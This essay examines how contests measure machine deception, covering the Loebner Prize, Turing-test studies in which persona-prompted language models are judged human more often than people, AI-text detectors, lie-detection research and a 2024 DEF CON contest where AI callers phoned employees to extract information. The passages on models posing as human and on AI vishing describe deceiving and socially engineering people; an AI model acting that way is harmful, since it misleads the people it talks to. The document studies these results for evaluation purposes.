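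Elbot, the winner in 2008, pretended to be a robot. It told a judge that it had poured milk over its breakfast instead of oil, and that the breakfast had rusted before it could eat it. In IOL's *UK university holds AI test*, Elbot's programmer, Fred Roberts, explains that it caught judges off guard by hinting that it was a machine, and that it too tried to dominate the conversation. The judges evidently thought that a machine trying to pass as human would not joke about being a machine. International Herald Tribune (2001) reports that a human contestant made a similar joke at the 2001 contest, replying "I need oil" when a judge remarked on the contestant's mistakes and asked if it was feeling OK.

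Three of the twelve judges took Elbot for the human, and one chose Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a Ukrainian teenager. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* calls Elbot's 25 percent the closest any program came to the 30 percent that Turing had forecast. One more judge would have made it 33 percent. The format helped the programs, because each judge had only five minutes to talk to a program and a person simultaneously, or about two and a half minutes for each. From 2010 the organisers allowed 25 minutes.

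Bruce Wilcox's Suzette won in 2010 by fooling one judge, because no other program fooled any. In Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010), Wilcox describes a judge who would not leave Suzette alone. The program's replies became irritated, then angry, then bored, and it threatened to hang up. Wilcox thought the round was lost, but the human in the other conversation had been so vague and confusing that the judge decided Suzette was the person. Anger excuses a character from answering questions almost as well as whimsy does. Even so, Suzette might have lost with a different confederate.

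Wilcox's wife Sue, a writer, gave his next entry, Rosette, a family, a home town, and likes and dislikes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Are You Chatting With a Human or a Computer?* Rosette won the main prize, but a separate panel of young judges ranked it last of the four finalists.

In later years the organisers chose the finalists by sending every entrant the same list of questions. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) includes a program that scored zero for answering "really, tell me more" when asked for consent to record the conversation. Such replies, which could have won a program the contest in 1991, could now keep it out of the final.

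BBC News' *The hobbyists competing to make AI human*, from September 2019, says that winning programs typically scored about 30 out of 100 and that none had ever fooled half the judges. That may be true of the open contests, but Weintraub's program fooled half of its judges in 1991. Robby Garner, who won in 1998 and 1999, recalled that his program fooled two judges the first time and one the second. The share of judges fooled by the winning program fell from 50 percent in 1991 to 25 percent in 2008, more likely because the later judges could ask what they liked than because conversation programs had got worse. The organisers also changed the judges, the time limits and the confederates over the years, so the record does not show how much of the fall came from each change.

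Loebner died in 2016, and the funding ended. The organiser's forum post, *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), which also contains Garner's recollection, gives further reasons for abandoning the old format. The contest had attracted too little public attention at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre that had hosted it since 2014, to interest sponsors, and the same few people kept entering. The last contest, in September 2019, was part of a four-day exhibition at Swansea University that drew more than 300 visitors, according to AISB (2019), the society that organised it. There were 17 chatbots and no confederates, and the visitors knew they were talking to machines. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won the award for the most humanlike program for a record fifth time.

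### What the prize measured, and what it missed

For 28 years the prize showed that the programs entered could not keep up an open conversation. Worswick told BBC News that it was usually clear within a few questions which contestant was the program. He had won four times by then, so he had no reason to play down what the programs could do.

It is much less clear that the prize measured progress in AI. Epstein said after the first contest that little progress had been made in the 25 years since ELIZA. But a contest can only measure the programs that people enter, and few researchers entered theirs. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who judged the contest twice, told BBC News that academics showed little interest and large technology companies showed none. Someone unofficially entered Apple's assistant Siri in 2013, and it came 14th. Apple designed Siri to carry out requests, not to pass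 for a person, so its low ranking is weak evidence of how advanced it was.

The Loebner results also gave no sign that large language models were coming. Rahimov and colleagues point out that the prize ended just as these models were emerging, and they cite a 2012 survey which found that entrants relied largely on scripted replies and hand-written rules. Language models came from a different line of work, so the results could not reflect them until one entered. Someone who judged the future of machine conversation by the winners of 2010 to 2019 would have expected slow improvement in scripts and backstories.

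Wilks and Catizone saw more value in the contest. They thought that nearly thirty years of theory had produced little robust conversation, and that only the Loebner entrants had got back to PARRY's level. They also said that CONVERSE followed the principle of "big data, small program", which is closer to how language models work than the approach of most entries. They had an interest in praising a contest their program had won, but their complaint about the theorists is fair. The 1970s research systems they describe had vocabularies of a few dozen words and could fail completely if one word was out of place.

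### Springs and aerofoils

Shieber did not object to prizes as such. His model was the Kremer Prize, which the British industrialist Henry Kremer founded in 1959 to award £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team led by Paul MacCready won it in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber gives two reasons for the prize's success. First, it had a clear purpose, because nobody was working on human-powered flight when Kremer founded it. Second, the goal was just beyond what engineers could already do. They understood the aerodynamics and the materials, so the winners needed no new basic discovery. Nobody ever claimed an earlier prize that a Paris newspaper offered for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, at a time when a hop of one metre could win an award.

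Shieber then imagines a da Vinci prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight of each year. The first winner has springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, so everyone else builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the study of anatomy and of birds has made a good deal of progress towards flight. None of it helps anyone jump higher, so the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress.

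Shieber thought AI was at that stage in 1991. He suggested that a committee instead award the money for important discoveries, as the Nobel committees do, and only in years when someone had made one.

Hugh Loebner answered in an essay, *Why a Loebner Prize*. His main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying it. He also wanted to advance AI, in the hope that machines would one day do all the work, and to see whether one person with a modest prize could stimulate work across a whole field. In reply to the objection about springs, he argued that an annual prize gives people time for long projects, because there will always be another prize to win. He added that research often has unexpected benefits. As an example, he cited Mozart's complaint in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside, and suggested that coaches might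 have had better suspension if people had been trying to fly with springs.

The argument about time is weak, because a yearly prize for the best program pays nothing to someone halfway through a ten-year project and pays repeatedly for improvements to the previous winning program. Four people (Weintraub, Richard Wallace, Wilcox and Worswick) won 16 of the 29 contests, which fits Shieber's prediction. Loebner could only hope for unexpected benefits, and Sharkey did not think the prize had had much effect on language technology.

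Shieber's fear that the prize would draw effort away from real research did not come true either, because researchers stayed away from the contest. Some still resented it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, offered a prize to anyone who could stop the contest, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. Salon (2003) reported that researchers called it a "bot beauty contest", but argued that Loebner's real offence was to expose how far they had fallen short of their promises. The researchers had indeed fallen short, but a hobbyist's chatbot losing to a person is poor evidence against researchers who had not entered systems of their own.

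Epstein defended the restrictions as a way of getting started. Computers could not yet fool anyone for long, so the committee planned to restrict the test in most years and hold an open one perhaps every fifth year. This was reasonable only if a restricted test measured a smaller amount of the same ability, and the 1991 results suggest that it instead measured the programmer's skill in finding a role with low standards. Epstein also thought the contest taught people as much about the failings of judges as about those of computers. Shieber objected that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment, which is why the results cannot separate the effects of the whimsical label, the imitation typing and the missing confederates.

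Loebner's case is strongest on his first purpose. Turing's paper did not say how many judges to use, how to choose the human contestants or how to combine the verdicts, and the committee learned how much these choices mattered only when it had to make them. Loebner wrote that the title of Shieber's critique, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, was itself proof that the contest would advance the study of the Turing test.

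## Who judges, and what sways them

Weintraub's program fooled half of its judges in 1991. That figure means little without knowing how often the same judges accepted a real person as human, because judges who call nearly everybody human are easy to fool. The human confederates that day passed as human in 17 of 20 judgments, or 85 percent, so the panel did see a difference between them and the program.

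### Sensitivity and bias

A judge's verdicts depend on sensitivity, which is how well the judge tells people from programs, and on response bias, which is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the evidence. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the two separately.

A trusting judge who cannot tell people from programs might call 60 percent of all partners human. Any program would then fool this judge 60 percent of the time, twice the rate in Turing's forecast. That would not be evidence of the program's skill, because the judge would also call real people human only 60 percent of the time. If another judge called the same program human 60 percent of the time but real people human 95 percent of the time, the program's fooling rate would be the same, even though this judge can often tell the difference.

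The theory assumes that each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how human the partner seems, and that the judge answers "human" when that impression is above some threshold. Impressions vary between conversations and follow a bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression that people make and the average impression that programs make, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the impressions spread.

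d′ = z(share of people called human) − z(share of programs called human)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. For the trusting judge, both terms are 0.25, so d′ is zero. For the other judge, d′ is 1.64 minus 0.25, or about 1.4. If a judge becomes more suspicious, their threshold rises and they call fewer partners of either kind human, but d′ stays the same.

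On this measure, the 1991 panel's sensitivity to Weintraub's program was about 1.0. The estimate is rough, since it rests on 10 verdicts about the program and 20 about the confederates, but it is well above zero.

A recent experiment came close to the example of the trusting judge. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into online groups of three to solve problems or write together, without telling them that some of their teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, participants called 52 percent of the AI teammates human, but they called only 56 percent of the real people human. Many of the other answers were "not sure". Yan and colleagues put d′ at 0.12, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

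Judges can also be biased towards suspicion. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, a 2026 study of online discussions, 61 percent of participants in groups without an AI believed that someone in their discussion was an AI. If the study had included only groups with an AI, a similar figure could have been mistaken for skilled detection.

### What 73 percent means

The three-party test prevents a general leaning towards "human" or "machine" from affecting the score. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of their 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with one group of 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and another of 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a confederate, so the programs competed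 against people much like the judges.

The formula for d′ changes slightly when a judge compares two partners. The judge picks whichever seems more human, so what counts is the difference between two impressions. On average that difference is d′, but because both impressions vary, its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1. The judge is right whenever the difference favours the real person, which gives:

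d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

The table applies this formula to the win rates that Jones and Bergen report. A win is a game in which the judge picked the program as the human.

| Contestant | Time limit | Win rate | Judges' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 min | 73% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 min | 56% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa-3.1, bare prompt | 5 min | 38% | +0.4 |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 5 min | 36% | +0.5 |
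| ELIZA | 5 min | 23% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 5 min | 21% | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 min | 59.3% | −0.3 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 15 min | 55.6% | −0.2 |
| ELIZA | 15 min | 16.8% | +1.4 |

A perfect imitation of the confederates would win half its games, because the judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent with its persona, so the judges were responding to a real difference between the program and the people, but they mistook which was which. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right 73 percent of the time. The minus sign indicates this reversal. Apart from this reversal, the judges distinguished GPT-4.5 from people almost as well as they distinguished ELIZA from people.

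Jones and Bergen explain the result by arguing that the test measures humanlikeness only indirectly, through how well a contestant fits the judge's idea of a human or fails to fit the judge's idea of an AI. They admit that a program that beats people has in one sense failed a test of indistinguishability. But they answer that people differ too, and that if two humans competed, one might regularly seem more human. They also wonder whether the confederates would have caught up if given the same persona instructions.

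That answer is fair, and it means the 73 percent figure doesn't prove that GPT-4.5 wrote anything a person wouldn't write. But it also means the figure measures how well GPT-4.5 appealed to a particular set of judges. A program that wins 73 percent of the time is more useful to a swindler than one that wins 50 percent, but it is a less exact copy of the people it competed against.

Judges' expectations of AI also explain some of ELIZA's wins. Several judges picked it as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they did not expect an AI to be rude. GPT-4o, a far more capable system, did no better than ELIZA when it had only the bare prompt, presumably because it sounded the way judges expected an AI to sound.

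The two groups of judges differed in how well they detected the programs. With the bare prompt, LLaMa-3.1 won 47 percent of its games against the Prolific workers, who could barely tell it from a person, but only 26 percent against the students, who detected it fairly easily. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could ask about things they shared with the confederates, such as campus lunch spots. The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they did better with nearly every kind of question. The confederates and some details of the prompts also differed between the groups, so the judges may not account for the whole gap.

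To check whether five minutes was too short for the judges, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games with 205 new Prolific participants, in which every conversation lasted the full 15 minutes. Judges spotted ELIZA 83 percent of the time but still did no better than chance against the models with personas. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. GPT-5's win rate of 59.3 percent was lower than GPT-4.5's had been in the shorter games, which could be due to the change of model or the extra time. LLaMa-3.1 took part in both versions, and its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65 to 56 percent, a drop small enough to be chance.

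### Outdated ideas about machines

In 61 percent of the five-minute games, judges made small talk about the contestant's day, job or other personal details. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. The reasons judges gave most often for their verdicts were writing style, such as a typo, and how smoothly the conversation flowed, which helps explain their mistakes. Questions about the weather and human experiences worked worst, probably because models are trained on so much text about both. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or used a stock phrase meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Few tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

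Judges often reached their most accurate verdicts by noticing what a contestant did not know. A contestant who did not know something that any AI would know was usually the human. To pass, a model has to hide most of its knowledge, which is nearly the reverse of what people expected when Turing proposed the game.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found judges relying on an outdated belief. They ran a three-party test in Finnish and preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance. Finnish makes up a small part of models' training text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But in the end, 17 of the 36 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

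The judges' favourite clue, colloquial Finnish, usually misled them. They took it as the sign of a human in 23 exchanges, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge asked what advice the contestants would give their ten-year-old selves. One contestant advised starting exercise early and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the other contestant as the human, whose advice was vaguer, because of a missing comma and a slangy verb form.

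In earlier imitation games where both contestants were people and one was posing as a member of a group, language was the best clue, because an outsider's phrasing tends to slip. The Finnish judges also relied on language, but the model they faced, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, could write colloquial Finnish well. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life or asked about things they thought a language model would find difficult.

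With 36 judges, the study's result is compatible with both chance and a moderate ability to spot the model. The study also included no weak program like ELIZA, so we can't tell whether these judges would have caught even a bad imitation. The judges' misplaced trust in slang is better established than the overall score, since it comes from their own explanations.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models in the American test can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, because they needed a persona from the researchers. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT and had it write the instructions itself. The resulting prompt called for short replies, hesitations, forgotten details and a little sarcasm, so this newer model had evidently worked out much of what judges look for.

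A judge can fail because the evidence is missing or because the judge misreads it. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which. They collected answers written by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. Each of 3,824 judges then saw one human answer and one AI answer. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's.

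A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source 98 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5. People did much worse, particularly with GPT-5. Judges had used length as a clue with GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were not longer and could be identified by their heavier punctuation and fewer typing errors, but many judges still relied on length. People who often used chatbots were better at spotting GPT-5's answers, perhaps because they had updated their idea of how an AI writes.

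Judges' accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. Judges of GPT-5's answers had a d′ of about 0.5 when they looked for the AI and only 0.2 when they looked for the human, although the two tasks are logically the same when both answers are on the screen. (Zhao and colleagues use a formula that gives values √2 times larger.) A machine may therefore do better in a contest that asks "Which one is the person?" than in one that asks "Which one is the program?"

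None of the models in this experiment had instructions to seem human, and the judges could not ask them anything, so the study shows how people interpret AI writing but not how they would do in a contest. It does support Yan and colleagues, who found that their AI teammates behaved in many distinctive ways that a computer classifier could use to identify them. The human teammates instead relied on impressions such as speed, fluency or a scripted manner, which had little to do with who was an AI.

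### When machines judge

A different judge might do better if the answers contain clues that people miss. Zhao and colleagues also had the models judge the pairs of answers. GPT-5 was far better than people at judging its own answers, with a d′ of about 1.5 when it looked for the AI and 1.4 when it looked for the human. GPT-4 was worse than people. Its d′ was about −0.8 when it had to find the human's answer, because it took the longer answers to be human when they were its own. People made the same kind of mistake about GPT-4.5, so negative scores are not unique to human judges.

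In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had software pick the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original human judges had been right in 55 percent of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, was right in 89 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76 percent. Several smaller or older models did no better than guessing. Every judge had the same text, so differences this large can only come from the judges.

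The persona prompt made the language models less accurate judges too. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96 percent of the time when the contestant had no persona and 59 percent when it had one. For people the figures were 69 and 40 percent. The prompt hardly affected GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in the choice of words. But GPTZero recognised ELIZA only 59 percent of the time, while both language models did so every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

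These results probably overstate the software's ability somewhat. The best judge models were released after the contestant models and may have seen their writing during training. They also read conversations in which a human judge had already asked the probing questions. Organisers also can't rely on a model's explanation of its verdict. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 listed greater detail as a sign of AI writing but tended to judge more detailed writing as human. People's explanations matched their choices better.

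### Detecting lies

Passing as human is only one kind of deception, and psychologists have studied the others for much longer. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, recognising 61 percent of true statements as true and 47 percent of lies as lies, which gives a d′ of only 0.24.

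People in these experiments believed a little over half of the lies they heard from other people, even though they knew some of the statements were lies. An AI system whose lies people believe 53 percent of the time has only matched the average human liar in these experiments. A report that an AI "fooled half the participants" therefore doesn't by itself show that the AI lies better than the average person.

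Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. In signal detection terms, the studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truth. The same seems true of individuals. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo of 247 groups of judges, which found almost no stable differences in people's ability to detect lies.

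*Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a 2011 review, suggests that people may rely on the wrong signs or that lies may produce few reliable ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the same two explanations for AI writing, but the evidence on lies points more towards a shortage of signs. According to *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, one set of simulations found that a slight preference among journals for positive results could produce findings much like the published ones even if lies gave no usable signs. Better judges might therefore identify many chatbots and still be unable to tell when either a chatbot or a person is lying.

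*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere et al., 2023) reports nine studies in which people judged statements by intuition or by one sign, how detailed the statement was. Intuition did no better than chance, but people who looked only at detail could consistently tell lies from truth. In one study, people with an explicit rule about detail were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people who considered four signs.

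*A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated two of the comparisons with 549 people. The explicit rule still did better, but only by 67 to 64 percent. Without an explicit rule, people who looked only at detail did slightly worse than those who used four signs. The advice may help a little with human lies, but it is unlikely to be much use against a language model, which can add any amount of invented detail.

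### Judges on alert and targets off guard

Everyone in these lie-detection studies knew to expect lies, just as a judge in an imitation contest knows that one partner is a machine. An employee answering the phone at work has no such warning. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims and people who narrowly escaped fraud, notes that people generally start by presuming others are truthful and need a noticeable sign to become suspicious.

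How suspicious a judge is can change the result greatly, even if the contestant and the judge's sensitivity stay the same. Suppose that sensitivity, measured as d′, is 1 for a particular program. An alert judge who accepts only 70 percent of real people as human will accept the program about 32 percent of the time. Someone who suspects nothing and accepts 99 percent of real people will accept it about 91 percent of the time. A contest with alert judges would therefore understate how often the program could deceive people who weren't expecting it.

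How much people believe also depends on whether they take part in a conversation or only observe it. Bond and DePaulo found that people talking directly to a speaker believed about 65 percent of what they heard, while those who only watched or listened believed about 56 percent. The studies differed in other ways, but experiments that compared the two roles directly also found that the people in the conversation were more trusting. An employee who gets a call from DEF CON has to respond to the caller, and calling a polite stranger a liar is awkward. The 300 people in the audience already know that the caller is lying, so they may wonder how the employee could fall for it.

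Alert judges can also type gibberish, set traps or ask the same question five times, which targets rarely do. Nobody in Yan and colleagues' teams had any reason to treat a teammate like that. Beating alert judges is therefore better evidence of skill than beating people who suspect nothing, but losing to alert judges is weak evidence of what would happen in an ordinary conversation.

Being on alert does not always help judges. The Finnish judges were looking for a machine and went wrong because they had firm ideas about how to spot one. Jones and Bergen's judges did worse than chance against GPT-4.5. Suspicious judges can also mistake people for machines, as happened to Cynthia Clay in 1991.

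In an extraction contest, unsuspecting targets help human callers as much as they help AI callers. An AI caller's success rate should therefore be compared with a human caller's, just as an AI's fooling rate in an imitation contest should be compared with a human's.

### Expert or lay judges

The first Loebner committee deliberately chose judges who knew nothing about computing. That choice is defensible because most people who meet a chatbot or a fraudulent caller are not experts, and Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator. A claim that a system can fool the public has to be tested on members of the public, because a panel of specialists would underestimate the system's ability to fool them.

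The argument for using expert judges is that they know where a program is likely to fail. Weintraub could say immediately how to expose his own program, but none of the judges was allowed to use that method. Relevant experience need not be technical. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Someone who had never climbed might not have noticed. If experienced judges also cannot tell the program from a person, we can be more confident that its success does not depend on naive judges.

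It is unclear whether experts are better judges. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and people's knowledge of language models or how often they used chatbots. Yan and colleagues found none with AI literacy. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, but not when asked to pick out the human's. But these studies compared ordinary people who knew more with those who knew less, and none recruited people who build chatbots or hunt for fake accounts. Jones and Bergen suggest testing specialists, paying judges for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback.

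Feedback could matter more than knowledge. Jones and Bergen's judges never learned after a round whether they had been right, so a judge who wrongly took slang as a sign of a human had no reason to stop. A few corrections might have helped judges get some of those verdicts right, because they were already responding to a real difference between the humans and the AI.

In 20 comparisons that Bond and DePaulo examined, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals were no better than lay people at distinguishing lies from truth. Across the whole set of studies, the professionals were somewhat more sceptical. Earlier researchers had reported exceptional lie-catchers, including US Secret Service agents, but *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* notes that critics have called those results a statistical fluke. Police officers seldom find out which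 of the people they believed were lying, so long experience may make them more suspicious without making them more accurate. A contest judged by such a panel would probably record fewer successful deceptions but more honest people wrongly suspected, and anyone who looked only at the deceptions would think the panel was skilled.

The right judge depends on what the organisers want to claim. To claim how many people in a group a system would fool, they need a sample of that group, preferably people who do not know about the test. To claim that nobody can tell a program from a person, they need the best judges available, which now include software. GPT-4.5 with its persona passed when students and Prolific workers were the judges, but GPTZero could still usually identify it.

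## How the points are counted and how much is luck

Even with well-chosen judges and targets, a contest's result can depend on how the contestants are scored. At DEF CON in August 2024, an AI team got more pieces of information out of strangers than a human team did, but lost on points.

### The John Henry match

The organisers of the phone contest, JC and Stephanie Carruthers, had not competed in its booth for almost 11 years, according to McKay. They returned to face AI callers built by Perry Carpenter, a cybersecurity writer, and Lisa Flynn, a human systems engineer. Each side had the usual 22 minutes to phone unwitting employees and earned points for each objective, or flag, it obtained.

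Carpenter (2024) describes the match from the AI team's side in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, on the blog of the security company KnowBe4. The AI callers bantered, made jokes and improvised, and obtained 17 objectives to the humans' 12. The humans still scored more points, 1,500 to 1,450, though everyone in the room, including the other contestants, had assumed the AI had won.

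Much better models have long since replaced the ones behind those callers, so the match doesn't show what AI callers can do today. It is still a useful example of scoring because Carpenter published both the points and the number of objectives.

Carpenter asked whether an AI caller could perform at the level of an experienced social engineer, someone who gets information by manipulating people, and answered "DEFINITELY". Seventeen objectives are more than enough to show that an AI caller could get information out of employees in 2024. Carpenter also writes that none of the employees hesitated or treated the voice as anything but a person's. But his answer compares the AI with experienced humans, and the evidence for that comparison is a single 22-minute session on each side.

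### What each objective was worth

The AI team averaged about 85 points per objective (1,450 ÷ 17), and the human team averaged 125 (1,500 ÷ 12). These averages assume that all the points came from objectives and none from extras such as costumes, which earn points in DEF CON's regular contest. The AI would have won 17 to 12 if every objective had counted equally, as at Hackfest, where each flag obtained by telephone is worth one point.

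A slight change in the weights would have made the AI the winner. The 29 objectives were worth 102 points on average. If the organisers had moved each value a tenth of the way towards that average, so that a 200-point objective was worth 190, the AI would have won by about 1,478 to 1,472. It would also have won with one more objective of the kind it was already getting.

Unequal weights are reasonable if the organisers want to know how much damage a caller could do. A caller who learns how the guards work can do more harm than one who learns which web browser the office uses. But if the question is how often people give callers what they want, each success should count the same. The human team did better on the weighted score and the AI did better on the unweighted count, so "the humans won" and "the AI got more out of people" are both accurate.

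Equal weights also involve a choice, because the organisers have to decide what counts as one objective. Hackfest treats the name of the antivirus program and its version number as parts of a single flag, and a caller who gets only the name may ring again for the version. If these were two flags, the same answer would score twice as much. A long list of minor technical details favours a caller who asks many quick questions over one who spends the whole call gaining an employee's trust, and a short list of closely guarded facts does the opposite.

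Contest organisers may set any weights they like if the contestants know them beforehand. In the bots-only contest of 2025, the jury also gave credit for innovation and creativity, according to DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, the winning team's account. But it is misleading to treat the total as a measurement of ability. A list of the objectives each side obtained, with their values, would let readers apply weights that suit their own question.

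### The caller or the plan

Carpenter thinks the humans won because their pretext let them pursue the valuable objectives at the start of the call, while the AI callers worked up to them. Carpenter attributes the difference to strategy, which a programmer can write into a prompt, and does not think the employees trusted the humans more than the AI.

If that is right, the winning margin came from work that people did before the calls began. The AI callers were also following human plans, in prompts of about 1,500 words each. The score therefore combines the quality of each side's human plan with the quality of its calling.

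Planning is a large part of vishing, so it is fair for a contest to reward it. An estimate of what a criminal gang with AI callers could achieve should include the gang's planning. But the totals can't be used to measure how well the AI talks to people on the telephone, because they combine planning and conversation.

Carpenter's explanation is plausible, but it comes from the losing team, after the event. The humans may have reached the valuable objectives early because they delivered their pretext well, noticed that an employee was in a helpful mood, or happened to get more helpful employees. To test the explanation, each side could use both pretexts on enough targets to even out differences between employees. If the AI did as well as the humans when it used their pretext, Carpenter would be right that the difference lay in the plan.

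The time limit may have mattered too. Callers keep the points they have already won if the employee hangs up or the 22 minutes run out, but those who build up to the most valuable question may never get to ask it. With 40 minutes a side, the AI might have reached that question, or its targets might have lost patience.

Hackfest's final round removes most of the advantage of weeks of research, though preparation still matters. On the second day, the four best callers each receive a randomly selected company and the list of flags only 30 minutes before they call. They may ask the audience to help with research and a pretext.

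### Could 17 to 12 be luck?

Suppose the two sides were equally good, so that each of the 29 objectives was as likely to fall to one side as to the other. The match would then be like tossing a coin 29 times. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12, in either direction, is twice the chance of 17 or more heads:

2 × [C(29,17) + C(29,18) + … + C(29,29)] ÷ 2<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.46

C(29,17) is the number of ways to choose 17 tosses out of 29. Two equal sides would produce a gap at least this large about 46 percent of the time. The usual standard is a gap that luck would produce less than 5 percent of the time, which here would have required a split of at least 21 to 8.

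The AI won 59 percent of the objectives, and the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from roughly 40 to 75 percent. The AI callers could have been somewhat worse than the humans or much better, so the result does not show that the two sides were equally good.

The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the objectives as independent, like separate coin tosses. An employee who has just told a caller which browser the company uses will probably name the antivirus program too, while a wary employee will refuse to name either. A caller can therefore complete half a dozen objectives by reaching one talkative person, which is partly luck.

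Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent observations the data are really worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

In this formula, n is the number of objectives and m is the number in each call. The correlation ρ ("rho") measures how strongly the results within a call go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Carpenter does not give the number of calls. If each call had about five objectives and ρ were 0.5, the 29 objectives would provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones. The equivalent split of those ten would be roughly six to four, and two equally matched sides would split them at least that unevenly three times out of four.

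The 50-point margin is even weaker evidence. It is smaller than the average value of a single objective, so one employee's decision to answer or not could have changed the winner.

### How many targets a fair test needs

To avoid the problem of related objectives, an organiser can record a single result for each target, such as whether the employee gave away one chosen fact. Each side then has a success rate. Suppose the true rates are 60 percent for one side and 50 percent for the other. The number of targets each side needs is approximately:

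n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 384

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 percent standard, which accepts a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference when the two sides are equal. The figure 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 targets a side is a sensible minimum.

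If a team could reach five employees in a 22-minute session, it would need 78 sessions, or nearly 29 hours in the booth. Its opponent would need the same, which is too long for a live audience.

A contest needs far fewer targets to detect a large difference than a small one. About 40 targets a side are enough to tell 80 percent from 50 percent, but telling 55 percent from 50 percent takes nearly 1,600, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of targets. A small contest could therefore show that an AI caller was far worse or far better than people, but it could not settle a close match, which is usually what organisers hope for when they pair an AI system with strong human opponents.

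### Project Debater and the preschool vote

An audience vote avoids having to weight objectives, since every vote counts the same. But the organisers still have to decide which votes to count and what to ask. In February 2019, when IBM's Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies and Harish Natarajan argued against them, the winner depended on which question the audience was asked.

The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) reports that 79 percent of the audience supported the subsidies before the debate and 13 percent opposed them. Afterwards, 62 percent supported them and 30 percent opposed them. Natarajan won because his side gained votes. The audience also said which speaker had better enriched their knowledge. More than 50 percent chose Project Debater and about 20 percent chose Natarajan, according to VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world-class debater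 in argument about preschool* (2019), while Synced (2019) puts the machine's share at almost 60 percent.

| What counts | Project Debater | Natarajan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in votes for the speaker's side | −17 points | +17 points | Natarajan |
| Votes for the speaker's side at the end | 62% | 30% | Project Debater |
| Better enriched the audience's knowledge | more than 50% | about 20% | Project Debater |

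Support fell by 17 points and opposition rose by 17 points, so both changes were in Natarajan's favour. VentureBeat wrongly reported that 17 percent had changed their minds in each direction, and gave a fourth result, an apparent draw.

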